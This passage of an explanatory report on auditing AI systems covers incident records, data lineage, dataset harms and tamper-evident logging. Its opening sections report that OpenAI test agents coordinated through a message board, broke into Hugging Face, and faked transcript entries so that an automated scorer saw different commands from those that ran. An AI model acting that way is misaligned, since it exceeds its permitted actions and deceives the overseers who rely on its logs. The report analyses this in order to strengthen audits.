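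Within those limits, they had an unusually large body of evidence:

| Record | What they received | Estimated coverage | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board | About 1.2 million entries | At least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned messages sent through the package store | Messages sent by other routes |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' written reasoning | A little over 90% of agent activity on the board | Lost or cut-off sections, no times for individual actions, some faked entries |

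The 95% figure is OpenAI's estimate, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. They did test the transcripts' coverage, by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though some of those agents' transcripts were incomplete. Any auditor can use this check when two records describe the same events.

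How OpenAI selected the transcripts also mattered. It first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That set would have limited the investigators to agents that OpenAI's search had already linked to the attack. They needed a broader set, and OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, chosen by a simple search for any contact with the message board. The investigators had planned to stay for two days but returned twice, and they substantially revised their findings each time.

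The investigators sorted the messages by purpose, estimated the times of individual actions, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They had much less evidence for comparison, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test and the transcripts came only from those that had found the board. Wijk and colleagues report that perhaps 30% to 40% of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, and that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had one of these tasks. To measure how much an impossible task raised the chance of misconduct, an auditor would also need the transcripts of agents that got such a task and behaved well.

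Some of the event records were themselves unreliable. The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries of this kind. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. (How to protect a log from alteration is a separate problem.)

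The investigators also could not read everything. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its reports alone exceeded a thousand pages. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

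Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers helped the investigators understand how the company had put the data together. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues in an interview with Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors primarily need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents gets no further than one with none. The Hugging Face case supports his claim about people more than his claim about documents, because the investigators learned a great deal from the documents.

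Hugging Face had its own records of the same events. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents and sorted them into some 6,280 clusters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. An incident log could count the breach as one incident, 700 or 17,600, depending on the unit. An auditor who compares two companies' logs has to check that both use the same unit.

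### What the law required OpenAI to report

California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of incident:

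- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm, where such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

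The Hugging Face breach killed or injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the clause's elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and thought the law arguably did not cover the breach. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy. On 10 August, an Office of Emergency Services official told state legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

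The investigators published their evidence of faked transcripts 16 days after that statement, and the evidence makes the deception element easier to argue than it was in July. But the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's controls. Goyal and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the law's exclusion of behaviour during evaluations, but that exclusion applies only to the deception clause and only to tests designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill. The requirement to show increased catastrophic risk is probably the bigger obstacle.

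Arnold and Llerena object that this gets the order wrong, because officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception or signals a greater danger until they have investigated it, and the report is supposed to give them the information to start. They would require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so their laws have the same gap.

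Even a report under SB 53 would have given the state little information. The law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

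The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider of a high-risk system must normally report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner for a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure. If the vendor's credit model unlawfully discriminated against women, the vendor might have to report it even though nobody was injured. In practice, this duty too will not affect credit scoring until December 2027.

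Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It is less clear whether this requirement covered the Hugging Face breach. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the main model was an internal prototype. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already public.

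### Testing whether an incident record is complete

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, partly over access to its incident records. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the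 Hugging Face hack*).

Outsiders cannot judge that reply from the number 80. METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers by the summer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the complaint is right, OpenAI alone had nearly twice as many, though the two counts may use different definitions. Neither count includes the number of test runs or an estimate of how many incidents went unnoticed. OpenAI's count may be higher because its agents misbehave more than its rivals' do, or because it looks harder for incidents. Anthropic, for example, reviewed its old tests and found Claude's break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

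In October 2026 METR proposed an assessment aimed at this problem. Assessors would survey a developer's internal record of misbehaviour by its models, then test whether that record understates the risk. The access this would need has some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot early that year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

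Assessors could test a record in several ways. They could plant known examples of misbehaviour in the event logs and count how many the developer's monitors catch, or read a random sample of transcripts that nobody had flagged. They could also compare two sources that find incidents separately. Suppose a developer's automated monitor has recorded 60 incidents and its staff have reported 40, with 12 in both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the 40 that staff found, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all incidents, its 60 imply a total of about 200:

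total ≈ (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different incidents between them, so the record would be missing more than half. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent. If staff and the monitor both tend to notice blatant cases, their records will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It will also be too low if there are incidents that neither source could detect, such as those in training runs that nobody monitors. Assessors should therefore treat 200 as a likely minimum. They would also have to consider how serious the missing incidents were, because a hundred unrecorded attempts to look up test answers matter less than one unrecorded break-in.

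## Data lineage: where the data came from and what was done to it

Some failures begin years before the first complaint, while a developer is collecting and preparing training data. To trace one, an auditor needs the data lineage, the record of where the data came from, each change made to it, and which models it went into.

Data lineage covers both the data's origin, called its provenance, and the changes made to it afterwards. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates lineage with a Wikipedia entry, which many authors keep changing after someone creates it. Some researchers use "provenance" more broadly, for nearly everything known about a dataset, including its licences, so an auditor who receives a "provenance record" should check whether it covers the changes.

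A datasheet describes a single dataset: why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and what others should use it for. The vendor in the loan example could write an excellent datasheet for its old loans without recording which models it later trained on them.

### Tracing a rejection back through the data

Suppose the bank rejects a recent immigrant with a steady income and few debts. Its records show that version 3 of the model gives most recent immigrants poor scores, although those it approves repay well. The auditor asks the vendor for the lineage of version 3. It forms a graph, in which each item points back to the items it came from:

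| Item | Made from | What the vendor did | Loans | Loans to recent immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan files | Three lenders | Collected them | 100,000 | 4,000 (4.0%) |
| Credit files | Credit bureau | Bought them | – | – |
| Joined table | Loan files and credit files | Matched borrowers by name and previous address | 90,000 | 600 (0.7%) |
| Filtered table | Joined table | Removed loans less than two years old | 80,000 | 530 (0.7%) |
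| Labelled table | Filtered table | Marked a loan "bad" if a payment was ever 90 days late | 80,000 | 530 (0.7%) |
| Training set | Labelled table | Drew 80% of the loans at random | 64,000 | 424 (0.7%) |
| Test set | Labelled table | Kept the other 20% | 16,000 | 106 (0.7%) |
| Version 3 | Training set | Trained the model | – | – |

The auditor works back from version 3 and finds the same low share of recent immigrants at every step until the loan files, where the share is higher, at 4%. The join removed 85% of recent immigrants' loans and only 7% of everyone else's, because the bureau had no previous address for most recent immigrants. Nobody at the vendor decided to leave them out, and the program ran without an error.

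The counts don't prove that the missing loans caused the rejection. To test that, the vendor could match the 3,400 lost loans by hand, retrain the model and score the applicant again.

Software can record most of such a graph automatically. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common combination in which DVC identifies the exact contents of every input file and MLflow records each training run and the resulting model. The web standard PROV gives such tools a shared vocabulary of entities (such as tables and models), activities (such as joins) and agents (the people or organisations responsible). The last column of the table takes more work, because someone has to know which borrowers are recent immigrants. A vendor can also leave a step out, which is one reason people are interested in cryptographic proof of what data went into a model.

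The same graph also helps the auditor check the label and the train-test split. The label "90 days late" is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether someone can afford the loan, but it also applies to borrowers who changed banks and forgot to move a payment. Because the vendor split the data by loan and not by borrower, the same borrower could be in both the training set and the test set. The auditor should check for this leakage by counting the customer numbers that appear in both.

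If one of the lenders had no right to share its files, the auditor can follow the graph forwards to every table and model that the files reached. Deleting the rows would not change the weights of version 3, so the vendor would have to retrain or withdraw it. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered this kind of remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Tracing one borrower's record is harder than tracing a whole file because, according to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026), existing systems do not give a complete and verifiable account of how training used individual records.

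### A label that measured cost instead of need

The best-known case of bias traced to a label comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing support and appointments, and by industry estimates they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital.

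The researchers had the algorithm's scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, the insurance claims it used as inputs, and the patients' later costs and medical records. They also knew what the algorithm's maker had trained it to predict. They had no contact with the company until they had finished their analysis.

The researchers first compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

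They then compared the scores with the label, each patient's total medical cost in the following year. By that measure the algorithm was roughly accurate for both groups. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

The explanation lay in the relationship between cost and health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including barriers to care that come with poverty, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill black patients are.

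To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
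| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of black patients. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding high-cost patients but better at finding ill ones, which is presumably the purpose of a hospital programme for people with complex needs.

The study's most quoted result is larger. It estimated that correcting the disparity would have raised black patients' share of those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The simulation relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which no model can predict perfectly. The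 46.5% therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect to reach it by changing the label.

The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the label with an index of both health and cost, and changed nothing else, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. In 2019 they still hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

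A lineage record with the entry "label: total medical cost" would have pointed an auditor to the problem on the first day. But the whole industry openly predicted cost, and the label alone could not prove harm. The proof came from the hospital's medical records, which measured patients' medical need separately from cost. An auditor may not need many such records. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, researchers used a sample of 1,024 patients to tell a biased cost label from a fairer one.

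### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a public index of 5.8 billion images that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It contained links and captions, not the images themselves. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

The datasheet published with *LAION-5B* warned of sexually explicit, racist and abusive content, and said that nobody should use the dataset as it stood to build production models. Developers did so anyway, and a datasheet cannot record such use.

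In December 2023, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION's dataset. Thiel's team at Stanford found them mainly by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those on child-protection organisations' lists. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says that the researchers did not view the material and that a Canadian charity confirmed matches where possible. None of this required access to a model or LAION's cooperation, because the index was public.

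LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it checked the index against about 16 million fingerprints and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had validated. Many of the links were probably dead by then, but LAION could still match them because it already had a fingerprint of each image. It had computed these in early 2023, after a study of how attackers might tamper with datasets, to prevent anyone from inserting false images into this one. Anyone with an old copy can clean it by comparing the two versions. The comparison makes the few harmful links hard to pick out because LAION also removed tens of millions of harmless ones.

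The models were harder to deal with. Stanford recommended that developers withdraw image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible, and the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, as PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports. Runway could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

A similar discovery in 2025 shows why a deletion may have to extend to models trained on the data. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes nearly 680 known or suspected images of abuse, or otherwise harmful images of minors, in NudeNet, a dataset for training nudity detectors. The charity had the images removed from the download site, then reviewed 50 academic projects connected with the dataset. Thirteen had used the images, and 29 had used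 a model trained on them, which the removal did not affect.

Outsiders can't run such checks on a private dataset. In 2025 Amazon scanned web data before training its models on it and reported about 1.1 million suspected abuse images to the American clearing house for such reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), child-safety officials complained that Amazon had not told them where the material came from, which could hinder the police. Amazon later reviewed the images, found that 99.6% were false alarms, and supplied the web addresses of the 4,376 it confirmed. For months, the officials didn't know where the images came from and couldn't find out that nearly all the reports were wrong.

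### Datasets without licences

A developer that downloads a public dataset also needs to know whether it may use the data. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets that developers commonly use to refine language models. The sites that hosted the data left more than 70% of the licences unspecified. The team cut that figure to 30% by checking the creators' papers and code pages. On Hugging Face, 66% of the listed licences fell into a different category of permitted use from the one the creator had chosen, often making the data look freer to use than it was.

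An auditor should therefore treat a licence label on a hosting site as a claim and check it against the creator's own terms. Other developers have built on the initiative's work. For example, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the initiative's tools to choose datasets.

Licence records for AI datasets are still poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets labelled with one of three popular open licences omitted the licence text those licences require. Only 28% of models trained on datasets with complete notices included those notices, whereas 74% of ordinary applications on GitHub were fully compliant. A missing licence text leaves the developer with little to show a court, though it doesn't mean that the creator objects to the use.

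Most models on Hugging Face can't be traced even this far. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of models there declare any training data. Records of where labels came from are often missing too. *VIDS* (2026) scored four well-known sets of medical scans against its own proposed standard, and they averaged 8% on provenance. The datasets are older than the standard, so low scores were likely. But three of the four don't record where each annotation came from, so an auditor couldn't tell whether a cluster of wrong labels came from one careless radiologist.

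### Inspection under court order

Large AI developers rarely publish their training data, but people who sue them for copyright infringement can sometimes see it, because American courts can order each side to show the other relevant evidence before trial.

In 2024 OpenAI and a group of authors agreed on rules for inspecting OpenAI's training data. The authors' lawyers and experts would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. They had to sign confidentiality agreements and could not bring recording devices. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

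The New York Times and the Daily News, which were both suing OpenAI, searched its training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. They had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased search results stored on one of the machines. The company recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or the original names, so the newspapers could not use them to work out where their articles had gone. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a change of settings that the newspapers had requested. An auditor who works on the auditee's machines should insist on storing working papers where the auditee can't erase them.

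Inspectors also can't examine data that no longer exists. OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on two collections of books, which it deleted in 2022, saying it had stopped using them.

Where a copy came from can decide a legal case. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books and scan printed books it had bought. But he held that the law did not excuse the company for building a library of more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. Pirated and purchased copies may contain identical text, so only a record of where each file came from could distinguish them.

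Courts have ruled inconsistently on training itself. Jewitt and colleagues contrast two 2025 rulings, one in favour of Meta and one against the legal-research company Ross Intelligence.

The plaintiffs in the OpenAI cases, which a judicial panel consolidated in New York in April 2025, have also sought evidence of the models' outputs. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Most of what the lawyers see in such cases remains confidential, so auditors outside the case learn only what appears in public filings or judgments.

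### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a compulsory template in July 2025:

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones |
| Licensed private datasets | Whether it used any, and of what type |
| Scraped websites | Names of its crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content |
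| Users' data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Synthetic data | Whether it used any, and which general-purpose models on the market generated it |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers give the total amount of data in very broad ranges, and the middle range for text runs from a billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They must also describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

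A newspaper could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped its site, but not which articles were taken. The owner of a small blog would probably learn nothing. If a developer had relied heavily on LAION-5B, the dataset would be listed in the summary, and the public could connect the model with Stanford's findings. The summary would not reveal a fault like the healthcare label, because the template covers data sources but includes little about how the developer used them.

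The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The bank's auditor could read the summary for the model behind the bank's chatbot, but the credit model's vendor doesn't have to publish one because that model isn't general-purpose.

### Where the trail runs out

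Even complete lineage shows only that data went into a model, not what effect it had. The Stanford report said the abuse images in LAION-5B probably influenced what image generators could produce, according to Fortune (2023). But it cautioned, in a passage quoted in Blaze Media's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*, that their presence did not necessarily have a drastic effect. A generator might produce such images by combining what it had learned from legal pictures of adults and of children. The surest test would be to retrain the same model without the data in question and compare the results. The loan vendor could do that in an afternoon, but retraining a large generator could be very expensive.

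Web-scale datasets are also too large for anyone to read in full. Hohensinner and colleagues cite FineWeb, a collection of web text with up to 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. One person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to finish it.

Random sampling doesn't help much with rare material. The 1,008 links that Stanford validated were about one in every 5.8 million links, so an auditor would have to check about 17 million random images for a 95% chance of finding one, by the rule of three. Matching against a list of fingerprints is far quicker, but it finds only images that someone has already identified.

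Synthetic data, which a model generates, can make the origin of another model's training data impossible to trace. A developer may train one model on another's answers, a practice called distillation, without knowing what data the other model was trained on. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that biases and private material can pass between models this way. Restrictions on use can also get lost. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a programming model licensed for commercial use even though its training data came from OpenAI's models, under terms that appeared to prohibit such use.

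The loan vendor could have the same problem. Suppose it trains version 4 on 100,000 invented applicants, of whom 4,000 are recent immigrants, and uses version 3's scores as the labels. An auditor who counts the groups in the training set will find no group missing, but version 4 will have learned to score recent immigrants as badly as version 3 did.

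## Whether the records can be trusted: tampering, selection and independence

The vendor in the loan example writes its own lineage records, and the bank writes its own logs and test records. An auditor who relies on these records needs to check whether anyone altered them, whether they cover the cases that matter, and who chose them.

Suppose the bank's software wrongly rejects an applicant on 3 March whose score of 0.26 is below the 0.30 cut-off for rejection. The applicant complains in May. An employee opens the log and changes the score to 0.36, which makes the rejection look correct. The auditor could not detect the change from an ordinary log file.

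### Chaining log entries together

The bank could protect its log with a hash chain, which uses hashes like those that identify files in a version history. The logging software hashes each new entry together with the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of the text and previous hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 501, score 0.22, approved | 0000 | a91c |
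| 2 | Application 502, score 0.26, rejected | a91c | 5e07 |
| 3 | Application 503, score 0.41, rejected | 5e07 | c3d8 |

The employee changes the score in entry 2 to 0.36. When the auditor recalculates the hash from the new text and entry 1's hash, a91c, the result is 7b42, which doesn't match the stored 5e07. The employee could replace 5e07 with 7b42, but the software used 5e07 to calculate entry 3's hash, so entry 3 would no longer match. To hide the edit, the employee would have to change entry 3's hash from c3d8 to 19f6 and then recalculate the hash of every later entry.

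An ordinary laptop can hash hundreds of megabytes a second, and the bank's 10,000 entries might take up ten megabytes. Keeping a hash chain therefore takes very little computation, but someone who controls the whole log can rebuild it just as easily. The rebuilt chain is consistent. Its last hash differs from the original, but the auditor can notice this only if somebody outside the bank kept the original hash.

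### Outside witnesses

A witness is an outsider who keeps that hash. The bank could send its latest hash to a regulator every night, or publish it. The hash reveals nothing about the applicants. In May, the auditor recalculates the chain up to entry 3, gets 19f6, and finds that the witness recorded c3d8 in March. If the bank sends different hashes to different witnesses, the witnesses can discover this by comparing the hashes they received.

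Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to check the certificates that identify websites. These logs arrange the hashes in a tree where each hash combines the two below it. The operator of a log with a million entries can prove that it contains a particular entry by supplying only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Witnesses stop the bank from rewriting an entry after sending out its hash. They can't help if the software wrote a false entry in the first place, as when OpenAI's agents faked commands in their own transcripts before the Hugging Face breach. The vendor could also log "version 3" beside every score while running a cheaper model, and the chain would preserve the false label. The method also assumes that the witness is independent of the bank and that the bank sends its hashes promptly. If the bank sends them at midnight, an employee can change that day's entries until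 then.

### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. When the vendor loads its scoring program and weights into an enclave, the chip hashes them and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer, producing a statement called an attestation. The auditor compares the hash with the one the vendor recorded for version 3, then checks that a key held only inside the enclave signed each score.

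The vendor can now no longer run one model and log another, which the hashes in a version history couldn't prevent on their own.

In 2024 Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, found that it slowed Nvidia's H100 chips by less than 7% for most typical language-model queries, and by almost nothing for large models with long inputs.

The method assumes that nobody can extract the signing keys from the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD processors. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted keys and could forge attestations. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the vendor has if it runs its own machines. The auditor could ask the vendor to run the model in somebody else's data centre, but would then have to trust its operator.

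An attestation also doesn't show that the model works well. If version 3 underrates recent immigrants, it will do so inside the enclave too, and the attestation will be valid.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the model's weights without disclosing them. For application 502, the vendor then calculates the score, 0.26, and a proof that the committed weights produce it from that application's data. The auditor's software checks the proof against the commitment, the application and the score. If the vendor reported 0.36 instead, it would have practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

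Like attestation, the proof stops the vendor from substituting one model for another, but it doesn't require the auditor to trust a chip. The auditor still has to assume that the cryptography and the proof software are sound and that the application data are genuine. The vendor might also use the committed model only when it expects to have to prove a score. To prevent this, the auditor could demand proofs for randomly chosen entries in a log that outsiders have already witnessed.

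The main obstacle is computing time. In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. The proof was less than 200 kilobytes, so it is easy to send to an auditor, but 15 minutes is too long for a chatbot's users to wait. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) concludes that this kind of verifiable computation is not ready for production use with the largest models. A scorecard with a few dozen weights is far easier, and the vendor could probably prove every score.

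### Proof of training data

None of these methods establishes how the vendor made version 3. The lineage record lists a training set of 64,000 loans, but the auditor has only the vendor's word that it trained the model on those loans and no others.

In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed ways for a developer to prove which data produced a model. The developer commits to the training data, the order in which the data were used, the random numbers, and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. The auditor then picks some of the intervals between saved copies, repeats the training for each, and checks that it leads from one copy to the next.

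Suppose the training has 100 stretches and the vendor secretly used other data in five of them. An auditor who repeats 20 randomly chosen stretches has a 68% chance of including at least one of the five, using a fifth of the computing that the original training took. Another check takes less computing. A model temporarily fits recently seen examples unusually well, so if a saved copy does no better on the loans it supposedly just saw than on others, the auditor has grounds for suspicion.

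Because of rounding, repeating the training on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same weights. The auditor therefore has to allow small differences, which a dishonest vendor can try to exploit. The bigger difficulty is that the auditor needs the data and the training program. A vendor that keeps both secret might agree to provide access only if the auditor works on the vendor's premises or inside an enclave.

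The vendor could keep both the data and the weights secret by using a zero-knowledge proof of training, but this is currently practical only for small models. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues used this method on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step used 16 images and took 15 minutes to prove, although checking the final proof took only 130 milliseconds. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days to prove.

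Even a perfect proof would establish only that those 64,000 loans produced version 3. It wouldn't reveal that the vendor had lost 85% of recent immigrants' loans in an earlier join, or that a lender had no right to share its files. If the vendor started from an existing model instead of random weights, the proof wouldn't cover the data used to train that earlier model.

### Four grades of evidence

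Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest kind of tampering it would expose, a scale that covers most of these protections. They write about AI agents that act with little supervision, but the scale also suits the bank's records.

| Grade | Evidence | Tampering it exposes | Tampering it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of what it did | None | Any |
| 1 | Logs under the provider's control | The agent edits its own record | The operator or provider rewrites the log |
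| 2 | Signed entries with outside witnesses | The operator or provider rewrites the log later | The provider invents entries before committing to them |
| 3 | Records from attested hardware or, as it matures, verifiable computation | The provider invents entries | Someone breaks the security of the hardware |

The audit gets the grade of the weakest record its opinion depends on. If the bank has witnesses for its decision log but identifies the model only from the vendor's ordinary server logs, its claim about version 3 has grade 1.

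The law often doesn't require records to be tamper-evident. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but doesn't require that tampering with them be detectable. They also stress that access and integrity are separate matters. Even with full white-box access, an auditor has only weak evidence if the company could have altered the files.

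### Sound records with gaps

A record can have the highest grade and still cover only part of what the auditor needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe this as "integrity is not coverage". In their example, a company checks web pages for changes by hashing what it downloads. It had made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public addresses, but its software stopped reading each download after about 8.4 million bytes. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content, and 74 of those had returned exactly the maximum number of bytes.

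If software reads only part of a page, the hash it calculates is correct but is evidence only about that part. The company could sign the hash, have it witnessed and calculate it on attested hardware, but none of these protections against tampering would reveal that the rest of the page was missing.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to come with a declaration of its scope, covering whether the reading finished, what population the record came from, and what its makers excluded and why. The bank, for example, might declare that its log covers all website applications from January to June and excludes those from branches, which clerks enter in another system. The auditor would then know not to apply any conclusion from the log to the branches. If a record has no such declaration, the auditor should use it only for the direct observations it contains.

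New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli examined New York City's oversight of AI in a 2023 audit and checked its progress in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* reports that the city still has no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use and relies on the agencies to report their own. Some of the city's risk assessments are voluntary.

The city's technology office replied that its latest annual report on algorithmic tools, published in March, listed a record number. Agencies could have become better at reporting, or they could just be using more AI. Without an independent estimate of the total, nobody can tell what share of the tools is on the list. A tool that an agency doesn't report may also go without the city's risk assessment, and an auditor who samples from the inventory cannot pick it.

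An auditor could check the inventory against records that agencies keep for other reasons, such as payments to software companies, contracts and staff accounts. This would miss free tools, and AI features that a supplier adds to software the agency already has. The city was due to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools and handle complaints from the public. City Hall said in the summer that the budget had six positions for the office, according to Route Fifty, but announced nothing further about its work.

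### Auditors that share the system's weaknesses

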